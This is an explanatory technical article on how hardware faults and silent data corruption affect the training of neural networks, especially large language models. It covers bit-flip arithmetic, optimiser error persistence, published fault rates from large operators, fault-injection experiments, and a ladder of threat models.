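# Protecting the training of deep learning models against faults, and when a model trained without protection is at risk

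## What are a training fault and an unprotected setting?

A neural network is a large function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets them, and one complete training computation is called a training run. A machine runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, changes every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process with new examples. Each small change of the weights is called an optimiser step. For a large language model, a run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. A worn chip, a cosmic ray, or a person who wants the model to misbehave can introduce a wrong number into the weights. Each step starts from the weights that the previous one left, so the machine's recovery does not remove the error. Later steps build on it, and some of it may survive into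 the finished model.

In *SNIFF*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020) describe how to steal a finished model by disturbing the chip that runs it and working out the secret weights from the changed outputs. Near the end, they add that protecting the learning phase "might be useful in case the learning does not happen in a protected environment", provided that accidental or deliberate faults are a real danger there. They cite one older paper for this, but don't explain what a protected environment is or how concerned to be about a model trained outside one.

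### One optimiser step, in order

A training step begins with a batch of examples. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) uses batches of 512 in its experiments. A garbled word in the batch distorts the calculation for one example. If the error is in the stored data set rather than in the copy loaded for that step, it recurs every time the run reads that example.

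Next, in the forward pass, the network turns the batch into predictions, layer by layer, mostly through matrix multiplications. The intermediate results are called activations, and a wrong activation feeds into every later layer. It can also have a lasting effect on the weights, because the backward pass reuses the activations to compute gradients. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found lasting damage from some forward-pass faults, above all in the calculations that set how strongly each word draws on the others. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective GPUs (the processors that do most of this work), slightly overstates the difference between activation and gradient errors. It holds that training uses an activation error and then discards it, whereas an error in a weight's gradient goes straight into the model.

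The loss is a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. A fault in that number alone does little harm, because the backward pass differentiates the loss formula and does not need the value itself. The wrong value misleads only the people and scripts that monitor it. A fault in the slope of the loss with respect to the network's outputs matters more, because every gradient for that example depends on that slope.

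The backward pass computes the gradient, which for each weight is how much the loss would change if the weight rose slightly. It works from the last layer to the first, and at each layer it computes the gradient for that layer's weights and another gradient to pass back to the preceding layer. An error in a weight's gradient corrupts that weight's update, while an error in the gradient passed back spreads to the gradients of every earlier layer.

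Large runs split each batch among many workers, each with its own copy of the model, and then average their gradients. Every worker ends up with the same average, even if it is wrong. Averaging over n workers divides one worker's error by n, but a large error can still distort the result.

Most runs then clip the gradient. If the length G of the whole gradient vector exceeds a maximum τ (1.0 in the experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues), clipping multiplies every entry by τ/G. One very large faulty entry therefore shrinks all the correct ones too. If G overflows to infinity, the factor is τ/∞ = 0, and the step discards the correct gradients from every worker.

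What remains goes to the optimiser. The common choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight θ, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η(m/(√v + ε) + λθ)

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and λθ pulls the weight towards zero independently of the gradient. (The equations omit a correction that matters only early in a run.) With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, one huge wrong gradient g adds 0.1g to m and about 0.032|g| to √v, so the weight moves by about 3.2η however large g is. But m keeps moving the weight the wrong way, by a tenth less at each step, and these movements add up to roughly 30η. The error in v decays far more slowly, halving in about 690 steps, and until it fades, correct gradients move the weight too little. In the extreme case, v overflows to infinity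 and the weight stops learning altogether. Altenbernd and colleagues saw a run stall this way when they switched clipping off.

The last operation writes the new weights, and the number format affects how long an error in them lasts. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes runs that feed 16-bit numbers into the matrix multiplications, add up the products in 32 bits, and apply the update to a 32-bit master copy of the weights. An error in the 16-bit working copy lasts until the run makes a new one from the master. An error in the master copy lasts until later updates happen to cancel it out.

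A training run periodically saves the weights and the optimiser's averages as a checkpoint, from which it can resume. If a checkpoint contains a wrong value, restarting from it reloads that value. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helps only if it was saved before the fault, and nobody knows which checkpoints those are if the fault went unnoticed.

### What a single flipped bit does to a number

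The 16-bit format is bfloat16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The exponent bits form a code E between 0 and 255, and an ordinary number has the size 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128), where M is the mantissa read as a whole number. The format covers the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but is much less precise.

A bit flip changes one stored digit from 0 to 1 or back. In the mantissa it alters the size by a factor of 1.5 at most. In the sign bit it turns the number around. The exponent is where the violence is. Xia and colleagues give the rule: flipping exponent bit j multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Take a gradient of 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001. Its code is 117, in binary 01110101, and the eight possible exponent flips come out like this:

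| Exponent bit | Before the flip | New code | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 245 | 2¹¹⁸, about 3.3 × 10³⁵ |
| 6 | 1 | 53 | 2⁻⁷⁴ |
| 5 | 1 | 85 | 2⁻⁴² |
| 4 | 1 | 101 | 2⁻²⁶ |
| 3 | 0 | 125 | 2⁻² = 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 113 | 2⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 | 0 | 119 | 2⁻⁸ |
| 0 | 1 | 116 | 2⁻¹¹ |

A flip that shrinks a gradient value to almost nothing removes one worker's contribution to one weight, which hardly matters. A flip that enlarges the value can do more harm. Suppose 1,024 workers all compute 2⁻¹⁰ for some weight and a flip turns one of those values into 0.25. The average is then about 25% too large, which training can probably tolerate. If the flip instead produces 2¹¹⁸, the average is about 2¹⁰⁸, and its square, which the clipping formula needs, is too big for a 32-bit number. The gradient's computed length becomes infinite, and clipping reduces the step to zero.

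Small numbers are the vulnerable ones, and gradients are mostly small. Every number smaller than 2 in size has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit never makes the number smaller. If the number is between 1 and 2 in size, the flip produces infinity or NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result and spreads to any calculation that uses it. The rule does not cover these cases or zero, which the same flip turns into 2. In an experiment that supports this arithmetic, Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit position in turn in the inputs to matrix multiplications, and only flips in exponent bits measurably affected training.

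### Kinds of fault

A fault is a physical or logical disturbance that makes a machine store or compute a wrong value. A transient fault, such as one caused by a particle strike, affects one computation and is gone when the machine repeats it. A permanent fault is a defect in the device that keeps producing errors, either because a bad chip passed the factory's tests or because the chip has aged. Many such defects cause errors only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads. Tyagi and colleagues count these intermittent faults as permanent because the defect never leaves, while Altenbernd and colleagues list them separately. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, worked with faulty machines from a cloud provider's fleet, some of which had first passed the provider's checks and began to fail only after use in training. Running a computation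 twice exposes a transient fault but may miss a permanent one, because a defective circuit can return the same wrong answer both times.

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when a wrong result raises no error signal and the run goes on to use it as if it were right. It is not rare at scale. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one event every week or two for its Gemini models. Error-correcting code (ECC) protects memory by storing extra bits that allow a small number of flipped bits to be repaired or reported. The common version repairs one flipped bit and reports two, but three or more can get past it. ECC in memory also doesn't catch a multiplier's wrong product, because the error happens before the product is stored.

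Attackers can cause faults too. Breier and colleagues list the types that the security literature usually assumes: a precise bit flip, a random change to a byte or word, and an instruction skip, where the processor omits one instruction. They also mention changing one instruction into another. A skip may not directly change any number. For example, if the processor skips the jump into the clipping routine, the training step runs without clipping.

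### Protected against whom?

In *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (2018), Khalid, Hanif and colleagues name four parties who might be untrustworthy (the cloud platform, the supplier of data or models, the hardware manufacturer and the user). They count 15 threat models, one for each combination of one or more untrusted parties. For the training computation itself, a list of six threat models, ordered from weakest to strongest, is more useful.

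1. Accident. Nobody sees anything or chooses anything. Whatever value the faulty circuit or the stray particle happens to hit is the value that changes.

2. Another tenant, meaning a customer who rents a share of the same machine. This person can read only their own memory, plus whatever hints the shared hardware leaks. They may be able to flip bits in someone else's memory by Rowhammer, which means accessing some memory rows so often that neighbouring rows lose their contents. Among the main injection methods that Breier and colleagues compare, only Rowhammer needs no special device.

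3. Someone with physical access to the hardware. Power draw and electromagnetic emissions show this person when a given calculation runs; on a small microcontroller, Breier and colleagues could pick out the single multiplications of one neuron, though a GPU in a training cluster is a far noisier target. Disturbing the clock or the supply voltage is cheap and crude. An electromagnetic probe is more local, and a laser can flip a chosen bit once the attacker has opened the chip's packaging. Each of these reaches one device at a time.

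4. One dishonest worker among many. Whoever controls it sees the current weights, its own slice of the data and the averaged gradient. No fault is necessary, because the worker can submit any gradient at all, at every step. It cannot edit what the other workers send.

5. Altered training software. A changed library or script has access to everything the program handles, on every worker, and can replace the loss formula itself. Its author has to plan ahead, though, and anyone who reads the code may find the change.

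6. A dishonest operator, who runs the machines. The operator can read and rewrite data, code, weights and checkpoints, and also the logs with which a customer might check the work. Khalid and colleagues have this party in mind when they warn that an untrusted cloud provider can manipulate both the training data and the network. At the limit, the operator can hand over a different model from the one the customer ordered.

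The rungs are ordered by power, not likelihood, and a defence against a high rung may not cover the lower ones. For example, a guarantee that the right software is running does not protect against a defective multiplier. The ladder excludes an outsider who only supplies poisoned data, because the machines then compute correctly on bad examples and there is no fault.

From the second rung up, an attacker is involved, and their aim may be subtler than ruining the model. They may want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has prepared. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might classify every ordinary stop sign correctly but classify a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. The attack success rate is the share of prepared inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. It can be high even when the model does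 well on every ordinary test, so good test results do not rule out a backdoor.

An unprotected setting is a training environment in which nobody checks for faults or for tampering by people or software with access. The term is vague unless it specifies which faults or tampering the setting is unprotected against. A company that trains in its own locked building, on machines it shares with nobody, has little to fear from other tenants but may still have no protection against a chip that multiplies incorrectly on hot days. A researcher who rents a cloud machine and repeats every computation on a second one is well protected against a faulty chip, but not against tampering by the operator who owns both machines.

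## How often does hardware corrupt training by accident?

The earliest published figure is Google's estimate of one SDC event every week or two for Gemini, which Xia and colleagues date to 2023. It describes one very large system and gives no rate per chip. Meta later logged 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six of them to SDC, which is 1.4% of the interruptions, or one every nine days. Meta attributed 220 others to faulty GPUs and their main memory, so SDC was a small part of its hardware problems.

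Later papers have misreported these numbers. For example, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours and that SDC accounted for 1.4% of those failures. The 2.78 hours is the average time between all 466 interruptions in the 54 days, including 47 that Meta had planned. The 1.4% is SDC's share of all unexpected interruptions, including those caused by software bugs.

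The best current data come from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector in production training jobs for 35 million GPU hours, as reported in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. The detector flags suspicious results during training and confirms them by comparing two executions of the same computation. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three showed up as training failures, such as a NaN loss, and training continued in the other 15.

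Meta's 54 days come to about 20.7 million GPU hours, which puts the two operators on the same scale:

| What the operator counted | Events | GPU hours per event | Interval on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: interruptions put down to SDC | 6 | 3.5 million | 14 days |
| ByteDance: all SDC incidents found | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| ByteDance: incidents that showed as failures | 3 | 11.7 million | 49 days |

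Meta counted only incidents that stopped the job, so the fair comparison is between its six incidents and the three that stopped jobs at ByteDance. Meta's rate was more than three times as high. ByteDance stress-tests its GPUs before training, which may explain part of the gap, but with so few incidents, chance could explain all of it. ByteDance's overall rate is also uncertain. If its 18 incidents were independent, they would be consistent with a true average of about 11 to 28. Some GPUs failed more than once, so the incidents were not independent and the real range is wider.

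Two other ByteDance figures are easy to misuse. Zheng and colleagues report finding 40 defective GPUs by rerunning suspicious stretches of training, but they don't give the GPU hours needed to calculate a rate. The 40 may include the 13 GPUs reported by Lei and colleagues, whose study shares several authors with theirs, so adding the two numbers could count some GPUs twice. Zheng and colleagues also quote 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months on ByteDance's clusters, but this category is much broader than SDC. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists jittery and degraded performance in it alongside SDC.

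### How a chip that passed its tests goes wrong

Zheng and colleagues tracked when each confirmed defective GPU first produced SDC. Tests before deployment caught 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% at around one year. The early cases fit manufacturing defects that the factory's tests missed, or weak structures that failed under their first real load. The late cases look like wear. These percentages are shares of the defective GPUs, so they don't give the chance that a GPU of a given age will fail. Calculating that would also require the number of healthy GPUs that reached the same age.

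A worn circuit can keep running but compute wrong results. A processor works to a clock, and at each tick its storage cells capture whatever the arithmetic circuit has produced by then. Designers leave some spare time before the tick, but heavy use gradually slows transistors and damages the wiring, so the signal arrives later. Once the delay exceeds the spare time, the cell captures a bit that has not yet settled, and the result is wrong. This is one reason why permanent faults can come and go with the voltage or clock frequency, as Tyagi and colleagues note. Zheng and colleagues relay a similar explanation from the GPU vendor's analysis, that repeated intensive computation changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors. The error rate of an affected GPU then usually climbs.

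Training ages a chip's circuits and also creates the heat and load under which aged circuits fail. Ma and colleagues saw the two worst of their faulty machines make the most errors in the first few steps of a run, and they suspect that the heavier load at startup is the cause. A chip with no timing margin left can fail in conditions that are normal for the chip next to it, so a temperature sensor will not identify the bad GPU. Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in temperature limits, clock frequencies or performance counters.

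Cosmic rays seem to matter much less. Altenbernd and colleagues call radiation-induced SDC comparatively rare on the ground, and the ByteDance data support this. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it first occurred, whereas an error caused by a stray particle would not be reproducible. They found no transient faults in 35 million GPU hours, which suggests a rate below roughly one per 12 million GPU hours. That limit applies only to the computations that the detector checked.

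The defects can be almost anywhere in the chip. Lei and colleagues examined eight faulty machines and traced seven of the faults to computation and one to memory. On one machine, the wrong entries in a large output matrix formed a regular pattern, mostly in groups of four. The cause was a single execution unit, one of the many small processors inside the GPU. Its matrix circuit produced wrong results, while the general-purpose circuit beside it produced correct results from the same inputs.

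Zheng and colleagues analysed 23 GPUs. On four of them, the first visible error came in an ordinary matrix multiplication, and on the rest it came in operations such as attention or normalisation. Those four GPUs multiplied matrices correctly in 16-bit formats but made errors in other formats, mostly 32-bit and 64-bit ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because wider arithmetic circuits have more transistors that can fail. Training does most of its multiplying in 16 bits, so it would be less exposed to these faults if the pattern held generally. But four GPUs are weak evidence, and the faulty execution unit that Lei and colleagues found was running a bfloat16 instruction, which is also a 16-bit format.

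### Why error-correcting code does not help

ECC computes its check bits from whatever value it receives. If a multiplier computes 3 × 5 and returns 14, the memory stores 14 with the correct check bits for 14, and ECC detects no error when the program reads it back. Error checks on network links miss such mistakes for the same reason. In its customer notice *Silent Data Corruption*, Google describes memory, storage and networking as long protected, but warns that a processor can miscalculate without any sign of an error unless software checks the result.

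This matches what operators see. Zheng and colleagues found no link between a GPU's ECC error count and its SDC. Lei and colleagues found faults in computation and memory but none in communication. They think the network's layers of checks may explain why they found none there.

In the one memory fault that Lei and colleagues report, a number saved during the forward pass had one bit flipped when it was read in the backward pass. ECC should repair exactly this kind of error, but it raised no alarm, and Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC mechanism itself had failed. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source in their own cases because ECC protects it, but in light of this fault, that is not a sufficient reason.

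### Why the published counts are too low

Meta's count of six includes only corruptions that stopped a job and were then recognised as silent data corruption. It misses any that let the job continue or that nobody recognised. If five out of six incidents never show up as a failure, as at ByteDance, a count of interruptions leaves out most incidents.

The rest are hard to recognise because they look like software bugs. Zheng and colleagues describe a crash in a model that routes each word to one of several sub-networks. A GPU made an error while preparing the routing, and the program ran for several more lines before stopping with an error about mismatched sizes, at a point where the code was correct. In another case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of the runs, at varying steps, and stayed normal in the others. A software bug would usually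 appear at the same place every time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. Engineers can spend days or weeks checking the code before they suspect the hardware, and an operator who gives up earlier will record a software bug or nothing.

Standard hardware tests miss many faulty machines. The vendor's diagnostics, which take hours, caught two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined. Zheng and colleagues report that the hardware tools they tried caught 30%. An earlier ByteDance figure was about 70%. Lei and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to their GPUs having already passed stress tests, which left mostly faults that such tests cannot detect. Faults can also recur after a GPU passes. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every offline test after a reboot, then produced SDC again a month later.

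Even the count of 18 is incomplete. To keep the slowdown at 0.86%, the detector checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications, and it did not cover some operations at all. One more GPU turned out to be faulty in a part of the model that the detector did not cover. Another raised six warnings in a month, but no offline tool could reproduce a fault on it, so the fault remains unconfirmed. Lei and colleagues also replayed whole training tasks to look for faults they had missed, and the losses matched. This is somewhat reassuring, but a GPU that errs very rarely would pass such a check nearly every time. Zheng and colleagues report that their system covers 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but that figure leaves out any defective GPUs that nobody has confirmed.

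The published rates could also be too high. Meta listed SDC as a suspected cause, so some of its six cases may have been something else. At ByteDance, a bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory set off the same alarm as a hardware fault until engineers found it. But the true rates are very probably higher than the published ones, because a false alarm prompts an investigation that a silent error does not.

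### Why an average rate misleads

One incident per 1.9 million GPU hours averages out to about one per GPU every 220 years, but the vast majority of GPUs have no detectable SDC and a few have it repeatedly. On the faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues identified, successive errors were seconds to days apart.

The defective devices also vary widely in how often they make errors. Zheng and colleagues replayed the computation in which each GPU's fault was first detected and measured how often the GPU got it wrong. The worst failed every time, and the mildest about once in a hundred million replays. Ma and colleagues found a similar spread on their 15 faulty machines. On the worst, about one in 35 of the attention layers' output values in the forward pass was wrong, while on another it was fewer than one in ten billion. The errors came in bursts, separated by long stretches of correct results.

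How often a faulty machine makes errors also depends a good deal on the workload. Three of those 15 machines made no errors while training a 16-layer model in the first experiment, but all three produced wrong gradients with a 32-layer model in the second. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. A run without errors is therefore weak evidence that a machine is sound.

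ByteDance recorded 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, with few repeats because it removes a GPU once it has confirmed a fault. Without a detector, those GPUs would have stayed in service and kept corrupting whatever ran on them. For an unprotected run, the share of defective devices is therefore more informative than the number of incidents. If the 35 million hours came from a steady pool of 10,000 GPUs, about the size of ByteDance's largest jobs in the study, 13 defective GPUs would be one in 770. The software vendor ZenML, summarising Meta's experience, gives a rate of the same order, about one fault per thousand devices, though this figure is second-hand and has no stated period.

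If a fraction q of devices is defective and these are scattered at random, the chance that a job on N devices includes at least one defective device is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 1/1,000, the chance is 63% with 1,000 GPUs and almost 100% with 10,000. A job on a handful of GPUs will most likely include none. A job that does include one may have many errors, far more than the average rate would predict.

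Removing bad devices should lower the rate, and Lei and colleagues believe it did in their deployment, which had 13 incidents in the first half and five in the second. If the underlying rate had not changed and the incidents were independent, a drop at least that large would still happen by chance about one time in twenty. Their explanation is plausible, though, because every incident came from a persistent defect. The improvement may not last, since 40% of the cases Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared only after about a year of use.

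## Which faults fade and which leave lasting damage?

A defective GPU can put thousands of wrong numbers into a training run without measurably affecting the finished model, or it can ruin the model within a few steps. The outcome depends on how much the training process limits and undoes errors, and how much it stores or repeats them.

### What limits an error

Normalisation layers act first, rescaling the list of numbers that represents each word to about the same overall size. If a fault makes one number in the list a million times too large, the layer shrinks the whole list, leaving the other numbers close to zero. The next calculation then gets almost no correct information about that word, but the numbers it gets are of ordinary size. This protection is partial because most current language models also carry the unscaled list past each layer on a separate path.

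Clipping does something similar for gradients. In a model with 100 million weights and a gradient of length 1, a typical entry is about 0.0001. If one faulty entry is so large that it takes up nearly the whole permitted length of 1 after clipping, the other weights lose their gradient for that step, which does little harm. But the faulty entry is 10,000 times the typical size, so with β₂ = 0.999 that weight's v rises to about 100,000 times its usual value. The weight hardly learns until v comes back down, which takes about 11,500 steps. If the fault instead hits a million weights equally, clipping leaves each of them an entry of about 0.001, and v rises by only a tenth. Clipping therefore prevents a fault in a single step from severely damaging many weights, though it can still severely damage a few.

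Most of the recovery comes from the training steps after the fault. The run computes its next gradient at the displaced weights, so the update moves them towards lower loss from wherever the fault left them. The weights usually settle on different values that fit the data about as well, so the loss can recover fully even if the weights never return to their old course.

### What carries an error forward

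Past errors persist mainly in AdamW's running averages, and how long they last depends on β₂. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95, another common setting, reduces the total change that one huge wrong gradient makes to a weight from about 30η to about 6η. The inflated v in the example above then recovers in about 300 steps instead of 11,500. The effects of the same fault can therefore last for different lengths of time in experiments that use different β₂.

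In his doctoral thesis, *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (2023), Yi He presents what he calls the first in-depth study of hardware faults in training. He ran more than 2.9 million experiments, mostly on image models. Each one simulated a single bit flipping in one of a chip's storage cells for one clock cycle, then continued training with the resulting wrong values. Depending on the model, 82.3% to 90.3% of the faults had no significant effect on final accuracy. Most of these runs ended slightly more accurate than the fault-free one. He suggests that the faults added useful noise, but the same pattern would appear if the fault-free run had, by chance, ended slightly less accurate than usual.

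Among the harmful faults, some produced infinities or NaNs. Others led to four new kinds of outcome, in which training went wrong for thousands of steps without a visible anomaly. Engineers later found one of them, which He calls SlowDegrade, in real data-centre hardware. The four outcomes occurred only when unusually large values appeared, within two steps of the fault, in either the optimiser's running averages or the moving variance in batch normalisation. Batch normalisation, which is common in image models, keeps a running average during training and uses it in the finished model. If a fault puts 10³⁰ in a running average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step, the error takes over 650 steps to shrink to 1, or almost 6,900 if the average keeps 99%. Language models mostly use normalisation without running averages, so for them the main concern is the optimiser's averages.

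He's condition is based on faults that strike once. A recurring defect may do harm without producing a large value, because small errors add up. If 10,000 errors each push a weight in a random direction, they displace it by about 100 times the size of one push, but if they all push the same way, they displace it by 10,000 times that size. Later updates counteract both displacements, but they have far more to correct in the second case.

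### What real defective machines do to a model

Ma and colleagues paired each of their 15 faulty machines with a healthy one that ran exactly the same computation. The healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from silent data corruption (SDC). To measure the errors from a single step, they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step, which stopped earlier errors from accumulating.

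On one machine, the wrong values in some layers were off by more than 100 times the correct value on average. But even in each machine's worst step, the faulty gradient as a whole differed from the correct one by at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's length, and on nine machines by 1% or less. An error of 5.1% can turn the gradient by no more than three degrees. These machines did all the computing for their models, whereas in a run with 1,000 workers, averaging would reduce an error of that size from one worker to well below 1%.

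When Ma and colleagues stopped copying the weights, the pre-training loss stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors until about step 450, and then its weights drifted quickly too. Most machines drifted at similar speeds, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the fault only starts the drift and that the shape of the loss surface drives it. If so, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of damage, since any tiny change could start the same drift. Tyagi and colleagues, however, treat this distance as a sign of hidden corruption. In their experiments it stayed near zero when faults struck up to 0.5% of steps and grew steadily at 1% or more, so the frequency of errors may matter.

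A fine-tuning experiment by Ma and colleagues supports the less worrying view, with one exception. They trained an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, hardware errors typically changed about 5% of the model's answers, less than the 6.7% changed by shuffling the training data differently, and accuracy stayed close to the healthy machine's 90.8%. But on one machine the loss rose sharply near the end of training and accuracy fell to zero, even though the model had scored 56.3% before fine-tuning. Similar spikes on other machines came earlier and those runs recovered, so whether a spike does lasting damage can depend on how much training remains.

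In a follow-up, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, trained a 24-layer language model for 5,000 steps on 12 defective machines. With ordinary settings, the worst machine finished with a loss only 0.17% above the healthy one. Less stable settings made the same hardware much more harmful:

| Setting | Worst result | Machines more than 0.5% worse |
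|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0005, β₂ = 0.95 | +0.17% | 0 |
| Learning rate 0.005, β₂ = 0.95 | one run diverged | 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0005, β₂ = 0.999 | +3.08% | 6 |

Pei and colleagues attribute the last row to instability, since a high β₂ causes more loss spikes even on healthy hardware. A high β₂ also makes the optimizer retain wrong gradients for longer, which may contribute.

They also conclude that faults do more harm during warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate gradually rises. When they began from a healthy checkpoint just after warm-up, the high learning rate no longer caused trouble, and the worst machine ended only 0.05% behind. But faults can still do damage after warm-up. In a second test, which began at step 3,000 with different settings, five machines ended more than 0.5% worse, even though the healthy machine trained smoothly over the same stretch.

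One of the 12 machines made no errors on the 24-layer model. When it trained a model with 6,144 numbers per word instead of 2,304, it produced huge gradients and then NaNs. Skipping the steps with NaNs didn't save the run, which diverged after 1,500 steps. This is only one machine, but it shows that a test on a small model can miss a fault that ruins a larger one.

### Where in the step the fault strikes

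Researchers can't choose where real faults occur, so they inject artificial ones to compare locations. Altenbernd and colleagues trained a model with 60 million weights and, in about one step out of ten, altered the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions on a single GPU. Bit flips in the exponent that could enlarge a number by a factor of up to 16 had no measurable effect on the final loss. Flips that could enlarge it by a factor of 256 or 65,536 raised the final loss, and those with larger factors produced NaNs.

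The backward pass was much more sensitive to faults than the forward pass. The gradient's length before clipping was normally about 2. Faults in the backward pass raised it as high as 10¹⁹ or to infinity, which faults in the forward pass never did. Faults in one forward multiplication raised the attention scores, which determine how strongly each word draws on the others, to as much as 10²⁰, but the final loss hardly changed.

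Xia and colleagues looked for smaller effects and found that some forward faults do last. They used two models of about 130 million weights and measured two differences in loss between a faulty run and a clean one:

D_max = the largest value of L_fault(t) − L_clean(t) from the first faulty step to the end

D_final = L_fault(T) − L_clean(T), where T is the last step

They then compared both with the largest differences between repeated clean runs. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in the output of one part of one layer on one worker.

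The faults that disturbed training most at first differed from those that did the most lasting damage. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each word, and the match between one word's query and another's key sets how much of the second word's value the first takes in. Faults in queries and keys raised the loss only slightly at first but left the largest differences at the end. Faults in the values, or in the MLP (the block of matrix multiplications that follows attention), caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Faults in the outputs of normalisation layers caused both large jumps and lasting differences.

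The effects differ because attention converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. A corrupted score can make a word draw on the wrong neighbour, but the result is still an average of ordinary values, so its size is ordinary too. The run then computes a gradient from the wrong pattern of attention, but the gradient is not unusually large, so clipping does not limit the error. A corrupted value, by contrast, produces an oversized output that raises the loss at once and that normalisation can scale down.

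However, even a very small effect can count as lasting here, because the largest final difference between clean runs was below 0.0005 for both models. Altenbernd and colleagues found that clean runs of their 60-million-weight model varied by about 0.002 after 2,000 steps from different starting weights alone. One of the runs by Xia and colleagues also lasted only 814 steps, about eight of them faulty, so the last fault typically came fewer than 100 steps before the end. The evidence is stronger for the query and key faults, which still left a difference when only 0.1% of steps were faulty, or about one step in the whole run.

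In the backward pass, Xia and colleagues found that a fault's location made little difference, because the damage depended mainly on the size of the gradient values it hit. Tyagi and colleagues, by contrast, found that faults in the weights' own gradients did little harm, while faults in activations or in the gradients passed back between layers crashed roughly 60% of runs at matched fault rates. A likely reason is that an activation or a passed-back gradient affects many weights at once. Tyagi and colleagues partly credit averaging, which dilutes an error in a weight's gradient across all the GPUs. That explanation is less likely because, when each GPU has its own share of the batch, averaging dilutes whatever the faulty GPU contributes, including errors that began in the forward pass.

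The two groups also disagree about the forward pass, which Altenbernd and colleagues found robust. The faults they studied altered single numbers, whereas Tyagi and colleagues reproduced defects that can corrupt a patch or a whole row of a matrix. The amount of a matrix that a fault corrupts may therefore matter as much as the pass in which it occurs.

### How often the fault strikes

Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, collected over 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replayed them on one of 16 GPUs. They trained two versions of GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million weights, 7,664 times in all. They sort the results by what the loss does:

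- In spike-and-recover, the run skips occasional steps that produce NaNs and returns to its normal course.
- In spike-and-degrade, NaNs are so frequent that the run skips too many steps to keep learning.
- In silent degradation, no NaNs appear but the loss settles too high.
- In gradual drift, the loss looks normal while the weights move away from those of the clean run.

Faults in up to 1% of steps had no detectable effect on final perplexity (the exponential of the loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text). Damage appeared when 5% or more of steps had faults, and earlier faults were more harmful. Even a fault in every step usually did no harm. In FP16, a 16-bit format, the median run with constant faults finished with a perplexity of 28.58, against 28.54 without faults. But the 95th-percentile perplexity was 192.4, so in a minority of runs, training completed normally but produced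 a very poor model.

Altenbernd and colleagues found a similar threshold with one severe type of fault in the backward pass. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 7.38 when the fault occurred at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten and 4.33 at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand it was 4.30, the same as without faults.

The number format changes how a run fails. For the smaller GPT-2, the results of Tyagi and colleagues were:

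| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

They rank FP8 as the most resilient format because nearly all the runs that finish are sound, but it also crashes most often. That may be a good trade for someone with no other checks, since a crash is hard to overlook. These percentages don't give the chance that a real run survives, because they depend on how many experiments used each fault rate.

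The experiments differ so much in scale and in the density of faults that their numbers can't be pooled:

| Study | Source of errors | Model and length of run | Share of steps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | real defective machines | 32 layers, a few thousand steps | not controlled |
| Pei and colleagues | real defective machines | 12 or 24 layers, mostly 5,000 steps | not controlled |
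| Altenbernd and colleagues | chosen bits in matrix instructions | 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, 1,000 to 10,000 steps | 0.1% to 100% |
| Tyagi and colleagues | replayed patterns from simulated defects | 124 and 355 million weights, full small-scale runs | 0.1% to 100% |
| Xia and colleagues | usually 100,000 corrupted numbers at a time | about 130 million weights, 800 to 950 steps | 0.1% or 1% |

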